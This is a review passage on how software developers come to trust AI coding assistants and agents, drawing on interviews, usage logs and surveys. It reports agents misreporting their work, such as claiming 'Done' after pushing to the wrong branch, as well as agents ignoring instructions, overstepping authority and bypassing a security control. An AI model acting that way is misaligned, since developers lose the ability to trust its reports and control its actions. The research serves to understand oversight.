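Developers can also carry expectations from an old tool to a new one. Some expected Copilot to behave like IntelliSense, which completes a line with standard code taken from documentation. One was frustrated at first because Copilot gave a different answer from IntelliSense. It took time to learn that using Copilot meant reading its code, comparing the logic with one's own and deciding whether to adopt it.

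### Learning by use

That developer took part in the second study from 2022. *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) asked 17 developers at one company to spend a week collecting "significant moments", when an AI tool had particularly satisfied, disappointed or surprised them. The developers sent in descriptions and screenshots, then discussed them in a one-hour interview.

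This design reduced the memory problem that weakened the PICSE interviews, because people discussed recent events with evidence in front of them. But it was biased toward surprises, since developers are unlikely to consider an unremarkable suggestion a significant moment. They may come to trust a tool mainly through hundreds of completions that work and attract no attention, and this design would miss most of them.

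When developers judged a tool in general, they considered its possible benefits and risks. They hoped to save time, get ideas and learn new languages. They worried about having to fix poor suggestions, who owned the code and whether the tool was "listening" to their work. One feared losing their "muscles" after accepting good suggestions for a while. Another wanted a "sensei" version of Copilot that would focus on what they could learn.

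Wang and colleagues relate these concerns to the three qualities in the Mayer model. Practical benefits correspond to ability, fit with the developer's goals to benevolence, and trustworthy processes to integrity. The wish for a sensei illustrates benevolence, because a tool could produce perfect code without improving the developer's own skill.

To judge whether a particular suggestion was correct, developers read through the logic, ran the code or put it through formal tests. They found this hardest when the suggestion was long or used an unfamiliar library. One developer spent half an hour finding an extra bracket. Another had to go back to the documentation and found that Copilot had used fields that were out of date or did not exist.

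Developers' trust in a tool can differ from their trust in a particular suggestion. A developer may think highly of Copilot and still reject what it has just proposed, or accept an obviously correct line from a tool they generally distrust. One interviewee showed what Lee and See call functional specificity, trusting Copilot with "small snippets of predictable code" without distrusting it for failing at jobs it was never suited to.

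The stakes also changed what developers were willing to do. The same interviewee was reluctant to use Copilot on code that could affect millions of customers and dollars. Wang and colleagues treat this as a change in trust, but in the Mayer model trust could stay the same while perceived risk rises. The explanation affects what would make the developer more willing to use Copilot. If they think it is worse at payment code, evidence that it does well there should change their mind. If they think it is equally good but fear the cost of an error, better tests or an easy way to undo changes might help more.

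### Expectations, configuration and validation

Wang and colleagues found that developers had trouble working out what to expect from the tool, getting it to behave as they wanted, and checking what it produced.

Developers preferred to form expectations from experience rather than marketing, and some learned by deliberately trying to break the tool. This took time away from their work, and one felt torn between writing code and seeing how smart Copilot was. Good experiences with one kind of work did not always lead developers to trust the tool for another. A developer who had done well with Copilot on prototypes was unsure about using it in production, and another trusted it for server code in C++ or C# but not for user interfaces. Early failures could end the learning altogether, and one interviewee's colleague gave up after a few tries. Another interviewee estimated that it took three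 good recommendations to build trust and one bad one to lose it.

Configuration at that time mostly meant writing comments or partial code to guide the tool. One developer trusted the tool more after discovering that comments led to better suggestions. Others wasted time refining a prompt when editing the code would have been quicker. Timing also frustrated developers, because suggestions could appear before they had finished defining the problem. One interviewee complained that Copilot had started as a co-pilot but had become the pilot. Another turned it on while building a feature and off while making small adjustments.

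Experience with a tool can be hard to interpret because a bad suggestion may come from a weak model or from a prompt that left out something important. Developers who misjudge the cause may distrust the model for a job it could do with better instructions, or keep rewording a request it can't handle.

Validation took effort because developers had to keep switching between writing and reviewing, which one developer called "mentally draining". Validation also affects how much they can learn from use. If a tool gives correct code 70% of the time and a developer notices only half of the errors, the tool will seem to be right 85% of the time. More use will strengthen that mistaken impression unless the missed errors show up later and the developer traces them to the tool.

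### Google's surveys, interviews and logs

*Understanding and Designing for Trust in AI-Powered Developer Tooling* (Murillo, Elizondo and colleagues, 2024) examines trust among Google's developers. According to a summary in Engineering Enablement's *Why developers lose trust in AI tools*, the researchers asked about trust in AI output in an internal survey and received over 1,000 comments. They sorted the comments by theme and as positive, neutral or negative, then conducted in-depth interviews and grouped developers by self-reported trust and productivity.

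Developers with low trust had different complaints depending on their self-reported productivity. Those who considered themselves productive had high expectations and found wrong suggestions disruptive. Among those who reported low productivity, some did not use AI and others thought it was not worth the effort. Productive developers with high trust forgave errors more readily because they valued many small benefits. A fourth group trusted the tools but wanted them to make a bigger difference to their work.

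The researchers concluded that people with high trust had reached an appropriate level of trust and did not follow AI blindly. Comments and interviews can support the claim that they did not follow it blindly, since people can describe how they check suggestions. They are weak evidence that the level of trust was appropriate, because that depends on how often the suggestions were right. The main recommendation was to let developers control how often suggestions appear and how confident the model must be before it shows one. That might help people who find errors disruptive, but would do little for someone who has stopped using AI.

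A separate Google study, *Identifying the Factors that Influence Trust in AI Code Completion* (Brown, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2024), allows a rare comparison between what developers say and what they do. The researchers first interviewed 12 Google developers, whose answers concerned the suggestion itself, their own knowledge, or the task. Most mentioned the quality of suggestions. Some were wary of long ones, which take longer to review. One had very little trust in C++ suggestions because they did not know the language well enough to judge them.

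The researchers then looked for signs of these factors in records of about a million multi-line suggestions shown to 59,000 developers. They used acceptance as a stand-in for trust, reasoning that a developer who accepts code becomes vulnerable to it. They used a statistical model to estimate how each factor was associated with acceptance, holding the others constant.

It reports the results as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 30% chance of acceptance gives odds of 3 to 7. An odds ratio of 1.2 means the odds are 1.2 times as high. The last column of the table shows how each ratio would change a suggestion's 30% chance of acceptance, a starting point chosen only for illustration.

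| Factor | Odds ratio | 30% would become |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer has Google's certification in the language's style | 1.305 | 36% |
| Model's quality score is one standard deviation higher | 1.231 | 35% |
| Code change is large instead of small | 1.146 | 33% |
| Developer has written nothing in the language recently, instead of a moderate amount | 0.909 | 28% |
| Work is an internal cleanup | 0.845 | 27% |
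| Suggestion appears in a test file | 0.792 | 25% |
| Suggestion is among the longest third instead of the middle third | 0.785 | 25% |

The results for expertise fit the interviews. Developers accepted more suggestions in languages they used often, and more still if they had the certification, which requires a lengthy review of their code. Developers may be more willing to accept suggestions they can judge. But Google's model was trained on code that followed the company's style, so its suggestions may simply have looked right to people who had learned that style.

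Data on which suggestions developers accepted gave little support to two findings from the interviews. Developers had said they trusted AI less for critical work, but a task's official priority had no significant association with acceptance. They had also stressed familiarity with the tool, but having seen about 100 more suggestions overall (one standard deviation) was associated with only a 2% increase in the odds of acceptance. Brown and colleagues point out that priority is a poor measure of how critical a task is, since a top-priority feature may have no urgent deadline. They also suggest that familiarity may matter most soon after a developer starts using the tool, or that people overestimate its effect.

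Interviewees said they trusted AI more for simple tasks, yet developers accepted fewer suggestions when making small changes, cleaning up code or writing tests. The researchers think developers may already know exactly what they want in such cases, so a long suggestion gets in the way. If so, developers reject these suggestions more because they aren't useful than because they distrust the AI.

The "quality score" was the model's own estimate of how likely the developer was to accept a suggestion, so its association with acceptance shows that the model could predict what developers would do, not that developers recognised correct code. Even when the model was extremely confident, developers accepted only about half of its suggestions. The logs also did not record whether developers kept the code they accepted, so a suggestion that a developer accepted and immediately deleted still counted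 as a sign of trust.

### Common findings and common employers

Developers in both Wang's study and Brown's trusted AI more with routine work than with complex or critical work, and found it hard to trust code they could not evaluate. Cheng's interviewees had the same difficulty with unfamiliar suggestions, so they turned to other people. Developers at Google and in Wang's study also wanted to stay in control. ShiftMag's *Google research* quotes one developer who doubted they would ever trust AI completely, because nobody fully trusts human-written code either and all of it needs review.

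Several of these studies share authors, so their findings are not fully independent. The same four people wrote the Cheng and Wang papers, and two of them, Denae Ford and Thomas Zimmermann, also worked on PICSE. At Google, the five people who wrote the code completion study also wrote the paper on survey comments, with four others. The agreement is more convincing where the Microsoft and Google groups reached similar conclusions separately, as they did on the importance of the task and of being able to check the tool's output.

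Some findings appear in only one study, often because of its method. Votes and badges came up in the interviews about online communities, while the effect of Google's style certification could only have come from Google's records. The fear of losing one's skills came up in Wang's interviews, but Brown and colleagues did not include it among the factors they drew from their own interviews. They were looking for factors they could measure in logs, so its absence does not show that Google's developers were unconcerned.

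Baltes and colleagues point out that employees of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which all have a commercial interest in adoption, helped write much of the research on trust in AI assistants. Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot, and Cheng and Wang both did the research for their papers during internships at Microsoft Research. Several of the studies also interviewed the researchers' own colleagues, who may be more guarded about their employer's products. However, recruiting inside the company let Wang's participants share their work without worrying about confidentiality.

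This does not seem to have produced flattering answers. Wang's interviewees complained that Copilot was intrusive and tiring to check, and Cheng's interviewees had used competing products. Access to Google's records also allowed a comparison that an outsider could hardly have made. The influence is easier to see in the companies' conclusions from the evidence.

In *Fostering developers' trust in generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Storer, DeBellis and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the code completion study, report that 39% of surveyed developers outside Google trusted the quality of AI output only a little or not at all. They call this "concerning" because these developers may be missing productivity gains, but they do not ask how many of the 39% were right to trust it so little. They also argue that trust makes developers more productive, because developers at Google who often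 accepted suggestions submitted more code changes. But those developers' work may suit the tool better, which could explain both why they accepted more suggestions and why they produced more. The completion study had warned against raising trust without limit.

The article recommends thorough code review and testing, and reports that developers who considered these processes rigorous at their organisation trusted AI more. In the Mayer model, such safeguards mainly reduce the risk of relying on a tool, so they are worth having even if they don't change anyone's opinion of it.

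### Newer tools and newer evidence

All these interviews are about tools from 2022 to 2024, and the earliest cover assistants that mostly finished lines or functions as people typed. Complaints about the timing of suggestions matter less to someone who hands a whole task to an agent. The difficulty of checking the output probably matters more, because an agent can change many files before anyone reviews them.

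*Vibe coding* (2025), which examined videos of people building software mainly by telling an AI model what they wanted, supports the general picture. Trust varied from one part of the work to another, grew with successful results and depended partly on the person's technical expertise. One developer began by accepting code with little inspection, but most seemed to avoid trusting the AI too much. A viewer of one video objected that "code review is not vibe coding". The study observed people at work instead of relying on their memories, but they had all chosen to publish what they did, so it shares the selection problem of the videos Cheng's interviewees learned from.

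Surveys suggest that distrust has become somewhat less common. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions*, from Google's research programme on software delivery, reports that 30% of developers had little or no trust in AI-generated code in 2025, compared with the 39% reported the year before. The earlier question was about AI output in general, so part of the difference may come from the wording. DORA also describes a "verification tax", in which developers use the time they save writing code to audit it, much as Wang's interviewees did in 2022.

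The tools now change so often that experience with them can quickly go out of date. Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (2026) compares this to a kitchen knife whose shape, weight and edge keep changing, so the cook has to relearn it each time. The article offers an argument rather than data, but the problem affects both what developers learn from peers and what they learn from their own use. A two-year-old video may show an assistant that has since changed, and a developer who gave up on the same assistant after a few tries in 2022 is also relying on old evidence.

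## How trust grows, breaks and recovers

A developer's trust in a tool can change within minutes, when a suggestion turns out to be wrong, or over months, as good and bad results add up. Few studies have followed it for long. Vukovic, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, reviewed 35 surveys and found that most were short-term. Researchers therefore rely on a few small studies for what they know about changes in trust. They know more about failures, but mainly from records that don't measure trust directly.

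### Second thoughts about accepted code

For *Trust Dynamics in AI Assisted Development*, Sabouri, Eibl and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 developers in depth and observed 10 to learn how developers define trustworthy code, how they judge it in practice and how their trust changes. When developers judged a suggestion, they most often considered whether they could understand it and whether it seemed correct.

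According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, an AI vendor's summary of the paper, the developers put correctness first when defining trust but comprehensibility first when judging real code. This is understandable, since a developer can see at a glance whether code is readable but may need to run tests to find out whether it is correct. For example, a readable function for counting the days between two dates can still get leap years wrong.

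The developers often changed their minds, and kept only 52% of the original suggestions. OwnYourAI counts 13 cases in which someone accepted code without evaluating it, 8 of which later needed correction. These reversals show that acceptance is often provisional, which adds to Baltes and colleagues' case against using acceptance to measure trust. A developer may even accept a suggestion while planning to rewrite half of it. Google's code completion logs would not have recorded such changes.

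### Ten days with Copilot

In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Rexin and colleagues (2025) surveyed the same 71 students three times about their trust. The students were taking an advanced software engineering course at the University of California, San Diego, and about half had never used GitHub Copilot. The first two surveys came near the start and at the end of an 80-minute class. In between, the instructor explained how language models work and demonstrated Copilot, including its mistakes, and the students tried a small task.

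Students took the third survey after a project of about 10 days. Each student used Copilot to add a feature to IDLE, a simple Python editor with about 23,500 lines of code. The feature takes a programmer from a function call to the function's definition. A solution needed only about 30 new lines, but students had to work out where to put them.

In each survey, students rated six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shortens the statements, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change from the previous survey.

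| Statement | Before the class | After the class | After the project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I trust Copilot's output | 3.18 | 3.06 | 3.31 |
| Its output is as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14* |
| I know what will happen next time because I understand it | 2.59 | 3.58* | 3.83 |
| I believe its output even when I am not certain it is correct | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |
| I prefer to use Copilot for my tasks | 2.38 | 2.89* | 2.99 |
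| Overall, I trust Copilot | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that trust rose on average. But the biggest change was in how well students thought they could predict Copilot, and in the Mayer model, predictability alone is not enough for trust. Responses to the two statements that mention trust directly barely changed. The students seem to have learned a lot about the tool but not to trust it much more.

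Students also differed widely in ways the averages don't show. When the researchers asked students directly whether their trust had changed, 49.3% said it had risen during the class and 16.9% said it had fallen. After the project, 39.4% reported a rise and 36.6% a fall. Of the 35 students whose trust had risen in class, 14 lost some of it during the project. Shah and colleagues think this happened because the project was harder than the class exercise and gave Copilot more chances to fail.

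The reasons students gave fit this explanation. Among those whose trust rose during the project, 57% mentioned correct code, while 54% of those whose trust fell mentioned incorrect code. More than half of the second group also said that Copilot needed a competent programmer to do part of the work. One student gave it the entire code base as context and still had to find the right file by hand.

However, errors did not always lower trust. Among students whose trust rose during the class, 26% mentioned incorrect output in their explanations. Perhaps they felt safer using Copilot once they knew where it was likely to fail. Expectations also mattered. Among students whose trust stayed the same after the project, 29% said Copilot had performed as they expected.

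The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of using Copilot from the effect of the teaching. Students may also have seen the instructor's decision to teach the tool as an endorsement. UC San Diego Today's *How can computer science educators teach students to calibrate their trust* reports that the researchers planned to repeat the experiment with 200 students.

Trust can also rise because the tool gets better. *LLMs Integration in Software Engineering Team Projects* (2024) quotes several students who came to trust AI more over time, one of whom gave newer versions of ChatGPT as a reason. Another student came to trust it less: "I think I initially trusted it much more than I do now."

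### Do heavy users trust more because they use more?

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) surveyed 242 people in August and September 2026, 171 of whom used coding agents at least monthly. Among those 171, 68% agreed that the more experience they gain with AI tools, the more work they are willing to let the tools do. The respondents were recruited through LinkedIn groups and personal contacts, and most worked in Germany. The paper does not claim that they represent developers in general.

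That statement is one of four in the survey's *trust index*. The others concern whether AI tools make respondents more productive, whether the tools are over-hyped (which counts against trust), and whether respondents often trust the tools more than themselves. The index is the average of the four answers, each scored from 0 to 1. A separate *usage index* combines how long a person has used AI tools with how often they use coding agents, giving frequency double weight.

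A correlation between these two indexes would be hard to interpret, because one of the trust statements is about experience. The trust index also covers more than trust. Suppose a developer strongly agrees that the tools make her productive, disagrees that they are over-hyped, agrees that experience makes her delegate more, and strongly disagrees that she trusts them over herself. Her four scores are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0, so her trust index is their average, 0.625, which is above the midpoint.

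Even with a purer measure of trust, a correlation between use and trust would not show that use causes trust. Developers who already trust agents may use them more, and those who lose trust may stop using them. People whose work suits agents may both use and trust them more. Imagine 100 developers who all start with a trust score of 5 out of 10. Half get good results, rise to 7 and use agents every day, while the other half fall to 3 and almost stop using them. Average trust has not changed, but in a survey, heavy users would report far more trust in agents than light users.

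Shah and colleagues avoided part of this problem by following the same students through a project that required all of them to use Copilot. A stronger test would randomly give some developers an agent for several months and measure everyone's trust throughout.

### What goes wrong, and who puts it right

Most of the problems that Tang and colleagues found in real coding sessions did not damage the software. In 90.50% of the 16,118 episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust, for example by having to explain the task again or recheck the work. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as rewriting a project's history and deleting work that the developer had not yet saved to it.

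These figures are approximate because the AI model that rated the damage agreed with human experts in only 64% of the cases the experts checked. The researchers used the label "trust cost" but did not measure trust.

The logs show how the problem ended in only 9.33% of episodes. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. Agents may catch more of their own mistakes than these figures show, since an error that an agent fixed before anyone complained would not usually count as an episode. Still, developers can't assume that an agent will notice a mistake they don't point out.

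Problems also tended to occur in consecutive sessions. After a session with at least one problem, the next session on the same project had a 51.9% chance of another, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. Some extra caution after a bad session is therefore reasonable, although the cause may be a difficult project rather than the agent.

False reports can damage trust more than faulty code, because developers often rely on the report to decide what to check. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) classified 339 claims that agents had made about their work and then withdrawn or corrected when users challenged them. The agents had overstated their success in 69.3% of these claims. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong branch, so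 the pull request that the user cared about had not changed.

Yang and colleagues also examined 435 work reports from a random sample of sessions. Of these, 37.24% contained at least one claim that contradicted the agent's own records or went beyond them. Some of the claims that went beyond the records may have been true, but the agent had no adequate basis for making them. If reports are independent, a developer who receives five has about a 90% chance of getting at least one with a contradictory or unsupported claim.

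Sorting out a challenged report typically took three more messages from the user and five and a half minutes of recorded agent time, though some cases took far longer. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in a random sample from other sessions. The figure was still 30.71% without the messages that first raised the problem. But the software was often still broken, so users may have been annoyed by the fault as much as by the false report. The study does not independently confirm Tang's findings, because its challenged claims came from Tang's collection.

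False reports may also make developers doubt an agent's integrity, and that doubt could spread to unrelated tasks. But neither study tested how much false reports damage trust.

### Whether people delegate again

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people directly whether a failure would stop them from delegating. They first used 163,487 Reddit posts to compile MANDATE, a list of 23 *delegation failures*, in which an agent handles a task in a way the user did not expect. The list leaves out simple inability, such as failing to solve a hard coding problem. Users most often reported agents running on without making progress, followed by agents ignoring an explicit instruction and departing from an agreed plan.

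In July and August 2026, 73 experienced users of AI agents each read scenarios illustrating five of the failures. They said whether they had experienced each failure, how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice and how likely they would be to delegate again. They said they would be least likely to delegate again after an agent bypassed a security control, with an average rating of 2.14 out of 5. They tended to expect the failures they considered most serious to be the hardest to notice.

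People who had experienced a failure were more willing to delegate again than those who only thought it could happen, by 0.87 points on the five-point scale. They also rated the failure as less serious. Mittal and colleagues compare this with research on risky choices outside software, which found that people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to one they have learned about through experience.

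A simpler explanation may be that the study recruited people who already delegated to agents, most of them very often, so it would have missed anyone who had stopped using them because of a bad failure. The failures that participants remembered may also have been milder than those in the scenarios. The results show that many users carry on after a failure, but they don't rule out lasting harm to their trust.

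An interviewer who asks engineers what made them lose trust will hear about memorable failures, which may not be the common ones. Before showing the scenarios, the study's researchers asked participants to describe a failure they had experienced. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific one, and those failures covered 14 of the 23 types. Of the 16 people who later rated excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, yet nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

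### Good and bad experiences

According to OwnYourAI's summary of a paper by Sabouri and colleagues, good experiences raised developers' trust, while bad ones did not affect it because developers saw errors as limitations of the tool. This claim does not appear in the paper's abstract, and the summary is inconsistent about another result. It says that developers accepted 82% of 142 suggestions and that 52% stayed in the code, but then says that 48% of the accepted suggestions did not last. If 52% of all the suggestions stayed, developers dropped only about 36% of those they had accepted. The claim about trust also appears to rest on the 10 developers in the observation study, which is too few to establish a general rule.

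However, other evidence shows that bad experiences can lower trust. One interviewee of Wang and colleagues estimated that one bad recommendation undoes three good ones, but that is only one person's rule of thumb. The student study by Shah and colleagues is stronger evidence. Twenty-six of its 71 students said their trust had fallen during the project, and 14 of them mentioned incorrect code, though the study did not measure the effect of each bad experience.

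How much a failure *should* lower trust depends on what the developer expected. Suppose three developers have each tried an agent on 20 tasks and estimate its reliability from its success rate so far. The table shows how one more task would change each estimate.

| Successes so far | Estimate | After another success | After a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 90.5% | 85.7% |
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 76.2% | 71.4% |
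| 6 of 20 | 30% | 33.3% | 28.6% |

For the first developer, a failure changes the estimate nine times as much as a success. For the second, the ratio is three to one, which happens to match the rule of thumb from Wang's interviewee. The third developer expects failure, so a success changes the estimate more than a failure does. Reacting more strongly to good experiences than to bad ones can therefore make sense for people who expect little of a tool.

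Failures should lower trust at least somewhat. If trust rises after every success and never falls, a developer will end up overtrusting a bad tool. However, the calculation treats all failures as equally serious, and a developer might reasonably lose more trust over a deleted database than over a misspelled comment.

### Repair after a failure

None of these studies measured trust at all three points: before a failure, just after it and some time later. The closest evidence from software is what Mittal's participants said they would change after a failure. The most common long-term change, at 36% of answers, was to give the agent better instructions. When an agent had overstepped its authority, participants tended to restrict its permissions. When it had misrepresented its work, they tended to check more by hand.

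When one participant found that an agent had changed too much, they discarded all of its changes and redid the fix without it. Since then, they have spelled out the limits of each task and read the changed code instead of relying on the agent's summary. They called the failure only slightly serious and said they were somewhat likely to delegate again.

In this case, the participant began relying on the agent again without regaining trust in its summaries. In the Mayer model's terms, the participant had made delegation less risky. This may be better than a full recovery of trust, since the summaries had not become any more accurate.

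Most evidence on how trust recovers comes from outside software. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Their trust fell when a fault occurred and recovered gradually. Developers may find it harder to relearn how far to trust a coding agent, because they may not discover a bug for weeks, whereas the plant's operators could see how each run had turned out.

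Among people, the best response to a failure seems to depend on the kind of failure. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed participants job interviews with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology repaired trust better than a denial when the accountant was accused of not knowing the rules, but a denial worked better when the accusation was deliberate wrongdoing. People may take an admission of incompetence as a sign that someone will learn, and an admission of dishonesty as proof of bad character.

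This may not apply well to coding agents, which apologise readily. One Reddit user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times while stuck in a loop, and MANDATE lists excessive apology as a failure. In the cases that Yang and colleagues studied, the agents admitted or corrected their false claims, but many users stayed dissatisfied. The study didn't compare these agents with ones that refused to admit mistakes, so it can't show whether the admissions helped. Unlike a colleague who remembers a mistake after apologising, an agent may start its next session with no record of it unless someone has added a note to its instructions.

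## What developers delegate to coding agents and what they check

A developer can ignore a coding assistant's bad suggestion without harm, but a coding agent may delete a file, install a package or send data to another server before anyone reads its code, and the code may show no trace of it. A developer who uses an agent has to decide what to hand over, when to step in, which actions to approve and whether to accept the finished code. Trust can be right for one of these decisions and wrong for another. For example, a developer may judge the quality of the agent's code correctly but underestimate how dangerous its commands are.

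### Supervision from setup to review

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All used agents for professional work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. Thirteen had seven or more years of programming experience. The interviewer asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work. The researchers found four forms of supervision, whose order partly reflects those questions.

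Some developers tried to control the agent before giving it a task by writing standing instructions, banning certain code libraries and listing things it must never delete. One considered the instruction file their most important asset, while others left everything on the default settings. Several felt they had little control either way, because an agent might stray from its instructions. One developer had not chosen the settings because another team had installed the agent. Developers also knew little about what happened to the data they sent, including customers' data.

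Next, the developer and the agent draft a plan together, and the developer splits the work into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer had learned not to skip planning after an agent made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one elsewhere in the project. It is hard to know how much to explain, and at some point explaining the task takes more effort than doing it. One developer had to specify Python even when that seemed obvious. Another described asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent would code exactly that route, but the developer wanted the length of the stop to be adjustable.

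Developers rarely monitored agents as they worked, and most never looked at the agents' reasoning during a run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and the agents finished quickly. Developers who noticed trouble often relied on rough signs, such as an unusually long run. An agent's account of its reasoning was little help because it could sound confident and still be wrong. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, so one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

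Developers talked most about reviewing the code that agents wrote. How closely they looked depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line that belonged to a larger system, because colleagues would ask how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Unfamiliar code takes longer to understand, and one developer spent quite some time working out how to change a font size. Developers also had to review the code again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else.

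### Shortcuts in review

Developers used four shortcuts to save time on review. For example, some judged the work by the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. This is risky because agents breaking an explicit constraint was the most common problem in the sessions Tang and colleagues studied.

Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and could guarantee that they captured every requirement. Few projects have tests that good. An agent that writes both the code and the tests can also make the same mistake in both. For example, it may write code that wrongly rounds invoices down and a test that expects them to be rounded down. Passing tests also provide little evidence about the agent's other actions. The agent that Yang and colleagues describe passed 225 tests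 but uploaded its work to the wrong branch.

A third shortcut was to skim function names, the agent's summary of its changes or its diagram of them. The fourth was to defer to the agent in areas the developer did not know well. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". By contrast, in Google's records, developers accepted slightly fewer completions in languages they had not used recently. A developer can easily reject a completion and keep typing, but one who needs a feature in an unfamiliar language may have no good alternative to the agent, and so may rely on it without trusting it much.

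One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right about 94% of the time. If they always make the same errors, an answer they agree on is right only 80% of the time, the same as an answer from one agent.

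Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can check. The interviews cannot show how many errors developers miss when they use them. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and they mostly gave agents small tasks. Some of the shortcuts would be riskier on longer tasks.

### How much autonomy developers would accept

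Two larger studies examined where Microsoft developers want AI's involvement to stop. Both use one survey, sent to 8,000 developers in July 2025. *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025) analysed 860 valid responses. Developers were more open to AI help with tasks they rated as important or demanding, or for which they felt accountable. They were less open to it for tasks they identified with, although they used AI more for those tasks. Many wanted help with chores such as setting up environments and updating documentation, but not with mentoring. One developer wanted everything that touched the live product to stay "behind human gates".

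In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) then looked at how much autonomy 448 developers would accept. These developers came from the same 860 and had given written answers with enough substance to classify. The researchers used a five-level scale, illustrated here with a bug fix.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. None | The developer does everything | The developer finds and fixes the bug |
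| 2. Decision support | AI suggests, and the developer decides and does the work | AI points to a likely cause |
| 3. Consensual | AI does the work, but it needs approval to take effect | AI writes a fix and the developer merges it |
| 4. Monitored | AI decides and acts unless the developer stops it | AI merges the fix unless the developer objects |
| 5. Full automation | AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement | AI merges the fix on its own |

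Of the 1,535 answers, 74% were at level 3 or below, 10% were at level 4 and 16% were at level 5. The typical answer was level 3 for development, testing and operations, but level 2 for design and for work such as mentoring and communication.

Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI do the work, which is the step from level 2 to level 3 on the scale. Those who identified more with a task were less likely to let AI decide without their approval, the step from level 3 to level 4. Those who found the task more demanding were more likely to allow this. The associations were modest, with a one-standard-deviation increase in any of these ratings changing the odds by about a fifth. The accountability result is compatible with the larger analysis, in which accountable developers were more open to AI, because a developer who will take the blame for a bug can welcome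 AI's help with checking the code and still want to write the fix.

The survey asked where developers wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, so the answers describe hopes and limits rather than experience with agents they were already supervising. Three AI models assigned the levels of accepted autonomy from short written comments, and their labels agreed closely with those of human researchers on a sample. The paper mentions only in passing that the type of task, the developers' ratings and their personal traits together explained about 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy. Adding stable differences between individual developers raised this to 49%.

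### How much autonomy they grant

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in what developers say they already do. In a survey in August and September 2026, 203 current users of coding agents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). For testing, 53% of developers gave a 4 or 5, compared with 34% for planning. But differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in ratings, while differences between activities accounted for only 2.1%.

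Individual developers may still treat tasks differently. Suppose Ana lets agents work freely on tests but watches them closely on documentation, and Ben does the opposite. Their personal averages would be the same, and so would the averages for the two activities. All the variation would fall into the remaining 70.3%, which also includes measurement error. The result shows that developers don't share a strong view of which activities deserve more autonomy. An agent's freedom is therefore easier to predict from who is using it than from whether it is writing tests or plans.

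Fifty-seven percent of the developers said they watched agents' output and stepped in when needed. This is more monitoring than Dhanorkar and colleagues found a year earlier, perhaps because agents now take on longer tasks. Developers intervened mainly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command, perhaps because developers encountered or noticed fewer of these.

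### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues also asked how often developers approved seven types of agent action without close review, from reading files that contain passwords to using the internet. Among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant, and the sample was too small to show whether careful code reviewers are much more cautious about agent actions than other developers or no more cautious.

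The 61% includes anyone who approves even one of the seven types of action without close review. Someone who always studies destructive commands but doesn't closely check internet searches would count, though that could be a sensible way to work. The shares for single types ranged from 21% for reading sensitive files to 36% for internet access and connected tools. It is more worrying that developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and did not use more safeguards to compensate.

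Developers who knew of problems with agents did not review agents' actions more closely. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

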